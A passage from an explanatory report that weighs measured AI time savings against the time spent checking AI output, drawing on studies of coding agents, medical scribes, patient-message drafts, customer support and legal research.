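AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12%, which is not clearly different from zero. This fits METR's early 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down on mature projects. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so the age of the code may not fully explain the difference.

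### What happened to code review

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

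| For every 100 pull requests at the start | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed automatically | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Because a third of pull requests no longer went to a person, the number each reviewer looked at rose to perhaps 1.6 times its earlier level. Most of that increase was in approvals without comment, which roughly doubled for the median reviewer, while the number of pull requests they commented on stayed at about three a month.

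AI-written changes also took longer to get through review. He and colleagues compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, so it may include waiting, and the labelled changes may have differed from the others in other ways.

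Human review did not return to its earlier speed. Before the surge, 90% of the changes that a person commented on were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall times fell mainly because the company let more changes skip human review, including by having AI approve some of them.

Quality did not collapse as output grew. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed at about the same share of all pull requests, so each developer opened about 1.4 times as many reverts. In the week after merging an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been more active in general rather than occupied with repairing AI's mistakes.

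These measures can't show how many faults escaped, because they miss outages, unnoticed faults, and code that works today but will be hard to change in two years. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Less human review may also have kept some faults out of the figures, because reviewers are among the people most likely to notice that an earlier change needs undoing.

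The company therefore redesigned its review process and reduced human checking at the same time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Suppose a skipped human review would have taken 20 minutes and, in one change out of 50, would have caught a fault that the automated reviewer missed. Skipping the review saves time if dealing with such a fault takes less than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. To apply that test, the company would have to keep sending a random sample of changes to human reviewers and record what they find.

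### METR's late-2025 experiment

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning when people use AI, but this gets harder once they are used to having it. METR's second experiment began in August 2025 with 10 developers from its early-2025 trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 open-source projects, with the same random assignment as before.

Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates are imprecise, and METR also considers them unreliable because the developers and tasks that remained in the experiment were not typical.

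Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made people more selective too.

An experiment can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six tasks out of ten and 50% on the other four, and all ten take equally long by hand. The true saving is 26%, but if developers submit only the first six, the measured saving will be 10% even if the experiment is run perfectly.

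Developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the measured average time without AI would be too short, which would again make AI look less useful than it was.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), tries to estimate how much this selection matters. TFD combined the two groups and found a speedup of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to 20%. These assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, and the calculation cannot replace the missing data. Still,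 the results suggest that selection could hide a moderate speedup, though probably not a tenfold one.

Even a precise result would not have shown why developers were faster than in early 2025, because by the second experiment the models had improved, the developers had more practice, and many had switched to agents that can work through a task on their own.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected a gap like this, because AI makes it tempting to take on extra jobs that are now quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

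METR doubts that the gains are as large as respondents reported. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged AI in the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR was able to look up the work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

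### What experienced users do differently

Some evidence suggests that people get better at using AI. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points when both groups did the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after also allowing for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

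Users who had been with Claude longer went back and forth with it more and were less likely to hand over a whole task with one instruction, so they may have spent more time on each conversation. The extra time could still be worthwhile if more of their outputs were good enough to use. In the GDPval formula, raising the acceptance rate by four percentage points saves about 16 minutes a task.

It is unclear how much of the difference comes from learning. People who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results have probably left. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, without data on whether anyone used the result.

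Knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to rate users' expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

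Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, not programming ability. An accountant who has never written code can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when it breaks one. This makes sense if much of the work is checking, because the accountant can recognise a wrong result without reading the code. But the comparison is partly circular, because Claude rated expertise on signs such as whether the user corrected Claude or the other way round. A session that went badly could therefore make a competent person look like a novice.

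Over the same seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Each piece of work may have needed less repair because models or instructions improved. The share could also have fallen because people used Claude Code more for other work, since writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions.

Product design affects how involved people are, whatever their skill. Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. Users left more decisions to the AI in Claude Code even when both products used the same model. Someone who moves from chat to Claude Code may appear to have become more efficient when they have only stopped looking at intermediate drafts. They may also check the work after the session ends, where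 Anthropic can't see it.

### From approving each action to stepping in

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each action before carrying it out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people moved away from this. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had had about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.)

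Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users inspect each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it looks. A new user who dislikes an action can reject it when Claude asks, so they have less need to interrupt. Once Claude no longer asks for approval, interrupting is the only way to stop an action before it happens. The total number of corrections could have stayed the same or fallen. Relying on interruptions also saves little time if the user has to watch the screen to know when to step in.

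Inside Anthropic, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on staff's most challenging tasks doubled. This is better evidence of a real gain, because success rose as human effort fell. But we can't tell how much of the gain came from better models and how much from more practised staff, who were also unusually well placed to use the tool.

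Giving up step-by-step approval may lose very little, because people aren't good at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of action requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most of the actions are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

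Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If each approval takes five seconds, a user who has clicked through 100 of them has spent more than eight minutes, and would by then catch about one dangerous command in 20.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default on most plans, so users no longer have to approve each action. On these figures, the redesign saves time and catches more of the dangerous commands. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had something to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if people leave it running longer. The test covered only dangerous commands, so someone still has to look for ordinary faults in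 the finished work.

Users do seem to look for faults in an agent's work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that people interrupted Claude Code or objected to its response after 50.2% of prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote all the code. Code changes written entirely by the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone, though the two groups may have been working on different kinds of software. Even so, users can object often and still miss the most serious faults, perhaps because a security hole doesn't stop the program from working.

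Users would need to watch less closely if the agent stopped to ask whenever it was unsure. In Anthropic's data, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*'s sessions, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Asking more often helps only if the questions come at the right moments, and neither study could establish whether they did.

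### Developers who check less and developers who check more

A weakness of all the comparisons of new and experienced users is that they involve different people. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, instead questioned the same professional software engineers twice, in October 2024 and April 2025. Of the 95 who answered both times, 88 gave complete answers about how AI affected the time they spent on different tasks.

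Between the two surveys, 40% of respondents moved towards saying AI made them spend more time reviewing code, 23% moved towards less, and the rest gave the same answer both times. For testing, 42% moved towards more and 22% towards less. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. But when Vella and Blincoe grouped reviewing, testing and debugging together and compared them with designing, writing and refactoring, they found a clear shift towards checking.

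The engineers' comments were also mixed. One recalled using the tools much more cautiously six months earlier, "with a lot more fact checking". Another now spent more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure, or just a hallucination. The share who named maintainability as their main concern rose from 3% to 19%, which suggests some had started having problems with code they accepted earlier.

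It is hard to say which group was right. Engineers who checked less may have learned where the tools were reliable, or may have come to trust them too much after a run of good results. Those who checked more may have been giving AI harder work. Most participants also changed their combination of tools between surveys, so they were often judging a different system.

In both surveys, 84% of engineers reported improved productivity. But the share who said AI had made at least one aspect of their working experience worse, such as mental effort or the ability to concentrate, rose from 14% to 27%. Measuring only time may therefore understate the burden of checking. The surveys took place before agents were widely used, and nobody measured how long the engineers spent checking or what they missed.

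### What could make checking take longer again

People tend to give harder work to better AI. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, the estimated value of the average task, based on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose 27% in seven months. Anthropic considers these estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

In the search model, better AI may not reduce checking time if the firm also uses it for more consequential tasks. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the firm now uses AI for work in which a missed error wastes 20 hours instead of ten. The best checking time stays at about 12 minutes, though the firm still benefits because AI is doing more valuable work.

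Reviewers could also lose the skill that checking requires. He et al. cite research suggesting that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, and that relying on AI for long periods can erode it. For the erosion, they cite a conceptual framework by Lüders, Krużycki and Brandt, not a measurement of reviewers over time, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a developer who writes less code and approves more of it without comment gets less practice at both writing and criticising it. One of Vella and Blincoe's engineers complained that AI delivers a working solution without any understanding of why it works.

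If reviewers lost skill, checks would take longer and still miss more errors. If the average time to find an error rises from 5 minutes to 7.5, the best length for a check at a 10% error rate rises from 12 minutes to more than 15, and escaped errors rise from 8.5 per 1,000 drafts to nearly 13. A firm might not notice the loss of skill, because reviewers may keep spending 12 minutes on each check and find fewer errors.

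In Anthropic's results on expertise, users rated intermediate did almost as well as experts, while novices did much worse. If the same holds for checking, experienced staff could lose some of their sharpness without much harm, and the greater danger is that new staff never become competent. A firm could guard against this by having junior staff do some work without AI, though that uses up part of the time AI saves. It could also plant known errors in a few drafts and track how many its reviewers find, which would reveal a decline before clients notice.

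Checking may also become harder if newer models write down less of their reasoning, because reviewers would have less to read when working out how a model reached an answer.

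## Net time savings measured in medicine, customer support and law

Medicine is a good test outside programming because clinicians must review and sign every note that AI drafts for them, and record systems log how long they spend on it. Customer support and law are useful comparisons because an error in a support chat usually does much less harm than one in a court filing.

### How an AI scribe drafts a note

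An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the note for the medical record. In Stanford's emergency department, physicians record the conversation on a phone. The draft appears in the patient's record within minutes, divided into the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The physician reads and corrects it, adds anything missing, and signs it.

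Clinicians reviewing a scribe's notes were in the room, so they can often spot a false statement from memory. Omissions are harder to notice, and memory fades if they leave the notes until the evening. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, point out that a scribe interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it, so it can leave things out, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent something. They want clinicians to verify medications, doses, allergies, negations, left and right, and the assessment and plan before signing.

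Record-system logs include time spent reading and editing a draft in the record, so they come fairly close to measuring a net saving. But the log in the Stanford study treated a user as inactive after five seconds without mouse or keyboard input, so it may have undercounted the time physicians spent reading drafts. Logs can also miss edits made in the scribe's own app.

Documentation time can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so studies need a comparison group. Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, found only six suitable studies published by 2024. In the largest, time spent on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes a visit among scribe users. It also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users, which leaves a saving of about 12 seconds a visit. Only one of the six studies set out to assess whether the notes were accurate.

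### Two randomised trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use the AI scribe Nabla, Microsoft's scribe DAX Copilot, or their usual methods. Over two months, physicians with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The estimated cut with DAX was 1.7%, not clearly different from zero. The two intervals overlap, and the trial doesn't establish that Nabla is faster than DAX.

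According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group. The 23-second difference would save less than eight minutes over a day with 20 patients. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so if those visits account for the whole difference, it saved about 78 seconds per use.

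A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger saving. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 practitioners received a scribe in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The scribe cut time in notes by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. Without the most extreme 0.5% of observations, which seemed to be data errors, the saving was about 20 minutes.

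Heavier use probably explains part of the difference from UCLA, since median use in Wisconsin was 71%. The participants were also volunteers willing to use the technology, and they saw at least 20 patients a week. Their after-hours work fell by about 11 minutes a day when Afshar and Baumann excluded extreme values, but the interval for that estimate includes zero.

The Wisconsin team also assessed quality in a sample of 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 3.97 for how well they synthesised information. An AI judge seems to have given these scores, and no notes written without AI were scored for comparison, so the scores can't show whether quality changed. In a separate sample of 6,110 notes, professional coders helped to assess how well the documentation supported the billing diagnosis. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for the others. This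 is useful for hospital billing, but a note that supports the right billing code can still contain clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

### Larger studies without random assignment

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe. Like He and colleagues' study of the software company, it used a difference-in-differences design, comparing adopters with clinicians who had no scribe at the time. The table gives the minutes saved per eight hours of scheduled patient time.

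| Scribe users | Documentation | All time in the record system |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 16.0 | 13.4 |
| Primary care | 26.9 | 25.0 |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 | 9.9 |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 | 2.8 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Used it in at least half of visits | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Used it less, or use unknown | 9.8 | 9.1 |

Clinicians who adopted AI saved 10% of their documentation time but only 3% of their time in the record system, where clinicians spent more than seven hours for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Adopters' time in the system outside working hours didn't clearly change, and they saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

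The total saving is 2.6 minutes smaller than the saving on documentation. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, such as reviewing documentation for accuracy, answering messages or dealing with test results. Even if clinicians spent all 2.6 minutes checking, that would be only about a sixth of the documentation saving. The study did not time checking separately or assess the notes. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so adopters may have differed from the rest in ways the comparison doesn't account for.

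The Stanford study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), compared 10,344 individual emergency visits, 18% of them with a scribe. After adjustment for the patient, setting and physician, a scribe was associated with 73 seconds less documentation per visit during the shift. But documentation after the shift rose by 9 seconds, and total time in the record fell by only 57 seconds. Over 20 patients, the saving would be about 19 minutes, compared with the 24 minutes that the paper calculates from documentation during the shift.

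Physicians decided when to use the scribe, and they used it more for younger and less seriously ill patients. If easier cases explained the time saved, physicians would probably also have spent less time on tasks the scribe doesn't affect, such as entering orders. Preiksaitis and colleagues found little sign of this, which makes the estimate more credible. However, an extra minute of unlogged reading per note would still cancel the 57-second saving.

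### Timing the review

A simulation in Toronto shows how much the choice of measure matters. For *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine primary care physicians during visits with people playing patients. Each physician had two visits with an AI scribe and two without, and had to finish each note before the next visit.

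| Average seconds per visit | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and handwriting | 329 | 100 |
| Conversation with the patient | 768 | 652 |
| Finishing the note afterwards | 155 | 209 |
| Whole visit | 923 | 861 |

The headline result, a 69% cut in documentation time (first row), leaves out the time spent waiting for the draft and reading it. The whole visit was 62 seconds (7%) shorter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians without AI did more than half of their typing during the conversation, so eliminating the typing didn't shorten the visit by the same amount.

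After the conversation, physicians with an AI scribe spent 99 seconds typing and waited 29 seconds for the software to generate the note. The remaining 80 seconds or so went to reading, scrolling and pasting, compared with about 20 seconds without AI. The extra minute is a reasonable estimate of the time they spent reviewing a draft, but it is rough because there were only nine physicians.

The simulation may have made the scribes look slower or faster than they would be in a clinic. Physicians had to copy the drafts into the record by hand, which better integration would avoid, but they also couldn't use their usual text shortcuts when writing notes themselves. The visit without AI always came before the corresponding visit with AI and involved a different patient. Murray and colleagues did not report on the quality of the notes.

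*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026) cites another simulation, in emergency medicine, with a more favourable result. Editing an AI note took 75 seconds and dictating a note took 125, so AI saved 50 seconds even after counting the time spent on corrections.

In everyday use in Sweden, clinicians who edited an AI scribe's draft took a median of 93 seconds, according to *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026). The average was higher, at 226 seconds, because some clinicians left notes open for a long time. Editing time was measured from the first edit to the last, so it included pauses but not any reading before the first edit.

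Editing didn't get faster with practice. The median editing time was 84 seconds in a clinician's first two months and about the same afterwards. Clinicians had received roughly five hours of training, so they may have done most of their learning before the measurements began. Alternatively, each draft may contain a certain number of things to fix, however experienced the clinician is.

Clinicians made no recorded edit to 37% of the AI scribe's drafts. They may have accepted these unchanged, edited them later in the medical record, or discarded them and started again. The data don't show which, so the time saved on these drafts could be large or negative. Clinicians who answered a survey estimated that a note took 4.7 minutes with the scribe and 6.7 without. But the survey went only to established users, and some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the scribe.

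### Errors in the drafts

Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both scribes. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial also recorded one mild safety event. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of scribes, gives hallucination rates of about 1% to 3%, depending on how researchers measure them.

Some errors by AI scribes are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported having no fun. More dangerously, after a patient described their cancer history at a cardiology visit, the draft note advised continuing chemotherapy. A cardiologist skimming a fluent note could miss that line, and another doctor might later take it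 for a colleague's recommendation.

Notes written without AI have faults too, and AI drafts seem to be roughly as good overall, with somewhat different faults. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments. The AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes, mainly because they were more thorough and better organised. They scored slightly lower for accuracy, 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. But in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, physician-written reference notes scored modestly higher overall than the AI notes.

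These comparisons concern drafts, but the notes that clinicians sign are the ones that affect patients. According to *From authoring to editing*, published studies of scribes don't measure whether clinicians catch the errors. A wrong statement in a note may never be discovered, unlike the cancers missed in the MASAI trial. A hospital could look for uncaught errors by comparing signed notes with recordings of the visits, if patients agreed.

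Even a rough estimate of how many errors get past review would help. If a scribe saves one minute per note but lets through one extra error in every 200 notes, it saves time overall only if those errors take less than 200 minutes each, on average, to deal with. Most wrong pronouns would take far less. An omitted allergy could take much more, though the main concern would be harm to the patient rather than lost time.

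### Why savings differ between clinicians

Much of the variation in the averages comes from how often clinicians use the scribe. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, only 32% of adopters used it in at least half of their visits, so the 16-minute average includes many visits without it. The Stanford study compared individual visits and found that frequent and infrequent users saved similar amounts of time per visit with the scribe.

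The time saved also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. A surgeon with a short template has less to gain than a primary care doctor who types a long history. Many hospitals already employed human scribes, and one such programme, described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, had cut documentation time by 36%. Emergency physicians who used AI instead of human scribes wrote more of the note themselves and spent longer on it. AI can still save money in such cases. At Wisconsin, the number of practitioners with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million.

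In the Swedish data, clinicians took about twice as long to edit on a phone as on a computer, and notes on telephone and online contacts took less than half as long to edit as notes on in-person visits. Experience may also matter, but not in a simple way. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* found no change for clinicians with up to ten years in practice, but 23% less time in notes for those with 11 to 20 years.

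Clinicians tend to estimate larger time savings than the logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, heavy users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two figures cover different kinds of time, and the survey also included lighter users, but as in METR's first trial, the self-reported savings were larger than the measured ones.

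Pooled results probably combine gross savings with net savings, which subtract the time spent checking. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload across 14 studies, most of low quality. In some of the studies listed in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, clinicians didn't edit the AI drafts, or it is unclear whether they did.

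Clinicians may value scribes for reasons other than time. Both UCLA scribes appeared to reduce burnout, though only one clearly saved time. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-system study, says the time savings are unlikely to fully explain the reductions in burnout found elsewhere. Looking at a patient instead of a keyboard may make a visit less tiring even when it takes just as long.

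### AI replies to patient messages

Hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' written questions. Haimovich and Fazel describe an early comparison done outside hospitals, using 195 questions from a public forum, in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to a physician's in 78.6% of evaluations. The chatbot's answers were much longer, and nobody had to check them against a patient's record.

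The time saving largely disappeared once the drafts were in use. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that physicians at UC San Diego Health with access to AI drafts spent 21.8% longer reading. Their replies were 17.9% longer, but the time they spent replying didn't clearly change. At Stanford, Patricia Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians used about 20% of the drafts and saved no time overall, though they reported less burden and exhaustion.

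The drafts save less time than scribes do because many replies to patients are only a few sentences long, whereas a scribe replaces several minutes of typing. The physician has to read the draft as well as the patient's message, and may still need to open the record to check whether the advice fits. If a reply takes 60 seconds to write and a draft takes 20 seconds to read, drafts save time overall only if more than a third of them are usable without edits.

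Physicians also miss errors in these drafts. In a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians answered messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The simulation and the time studies all used models that are now old, and better drafts would raise the share that physicians can use.

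### Customer support

Some of the best evidence of a net saving comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, so each issue took about 13% less working time. They finished chats faster, handled more of them at once, and resolved a slightly larger share. The measure covers all the time agents spent working on chats, including reading suggestions and rejecting bad ones. Customer satisfaction did not change significantly overall.

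The less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. They resolved about 30% more issues per hour, and the quality of their work improved. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The AI had learned from the chats of successful agents, so it gave novices advice that experts already knew. Experts had to read suggestions they didn't need, and may sometimes have accepted one worse than what they would have written.

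One might expect a different pattern if checking required expertise. A novice can use a suggestion they couldn't have written because the customer soon tells them whether it worked, and if it didn't, they try another. Support chats are also repetitive, so the AI's training data covers most problems, and each suggestion is short.

Suppose, in the search model, that finding an error in a suggested reply takes five seconds on average, fixing it takes ten, and sending it uncorrected wastes five minutes. If 10% of suggestions contain an error, the agent should check each one for about nine seconds, a small part of a chat that lasts many minutes. No customer tests each sentence of a report or a legal brief, and errors there can do far more harm.

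Some AI systems answer customers without an agent reading the reply first. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that its AI assistant handled two-thirds of its customer chats, and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. These were the company's own figures, and the resolution times measure customers' time rather than staff time. In 2025 its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again.

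Removing the agent eliminates the nine-second check, but every error then reaches a customer. Suppose an automated system answers 100 chats that would each have taken an agent ten minutes, and gets 15 wrong. The company saves staff time if sorting out each mistake takes less than about 67 minutes. That calculation leaves out the customers' time and those who give up without complaining. Errors can also have legal consequences. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

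### Legal research and writing

Lawyers have a stronger duty to check than support agents do. Joshua Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this checking will often take up the time AI saves. Lawyers must not mislead a court, and they remain responsible for what they file, even if AI drafted it. AI systems can produce false statements and don't reliably show where their conclusions come from. Lawyers therefore have to verify the output by hand, and the more work the AI does, the more there is to verify.

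Checking is most likely to cancel the time AI saves when a lawyer would otherwise have relied on cases they already knew. If AI saves two hours of drafting but adds 20 unfamiliar cases that take six minutes each to check, checking them takes up the full two hours. The saving is more likely to survive when the lawyer would have had to research the question anyway. Suppose a memo takes five hours by hand, two of them spent reading cases. If AI reduces the other three hours to one and the lawyer still reads every case, the memo takes three hours. Checking would cancel that two-hour saving only if it took four hours instead of the two the lawyer would have spent reading without AI.

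In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had law students do four legal tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 cut the time by 12% to 32%, depending on the task, but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz and other colleagues (2025) tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Upper-level law students completed six tasks using Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or no AI. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

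Productivity here means quality per unit of time, so those percentages aren't time savings. For example, a student who takes 20% less time and scores 10% higher is 38% more productive. The type of tool also affected how many errors got through. Students using o1-preview submitted some invented material, while those using Vincent submitted about as much as students without AI. A tool that links each claim to a source makes checking faster, but users still have a duty to check.

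The times in both trials included only the checking the students chose to do, which may have been less than a court requires, since students don't risk a fine or the loss of a client over an invented citation. The smallest saving in the first trial's range, 12%, is 29 minutes on a four-hour task. If checking to a professional standard meant opening five more cases at six minutes each, it would cancel that saving. The largest saving, 32%, is 77 minutes, enough to check about 12 more cases.

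Lawyers still need to open the cases an AI tool cites, even when the tool is specialised for legal research. When Varun Magesh and colleagues tested research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, the tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The products and the models behind them have changed since then. A better test of Yuvaraj's argument would have practising lawyers use current tools and verify every authority, then count their hours and the errors left in the finished work.

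### The results side by side

| Setting | Change in time | Change in quality | Was checking counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes, Lukac and colleagues | 9.5% less per note with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | No comparison of notes; users reported occasional significant errors | Within time per note, not separately |
| Clinical notes, Afshar and Baumann | About 20 minutes less a day | Better support for billing codes; no comparison of clinical accuracy | Within time in notes, not separately |
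| Clinical notes, Rotenstein and colleagues | 13 minutes less in the record system per eight scheduled hours | Not measured | Within logged time, not separately |
| Emergency notes, Preiksaitis and colleagues | 57 seconds less in the record system per visit | Not measured | Partly; silent reading may be missing |
| Simulated visits, Murray and colleagues | 69% less typing and writing, no clear change in the whole visit | Not reported | Yes, in the time for the whole visit |
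| Patient messages, Tai-Seale and colleagues | 22% more reading, no clear change in replying | Longer replies; accuracy not measured | Yes, as part of reading and reply time |
| Customer support, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | About 13% less per resolved issue | Better for novices, slightly worse for top agents | Yes, within working time |
| Legal tasks, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz | 12% to 32% less | Slight and inconsistent improvement | Only the checking students chose to do |
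| Legal tasks, Schwarcz and colleagues | 34% to 140% more quality per unit of time on five of six tasks | Better overall; some invented material with o1-preview | Only the checking students chose to do |

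## What surveys and economy-wide estimates say about lost savings

Timed results like these exist for only a few kinds of work. For office work in general, the most widely repeated figures come from surveys by companies that sell workplace software. The companies compare the time people say AI saves them with the time they say they spend making its output usable. But if people already allowed for checking time when they estimated their savings, subtracting it counts it twice.

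### Workday's 37%

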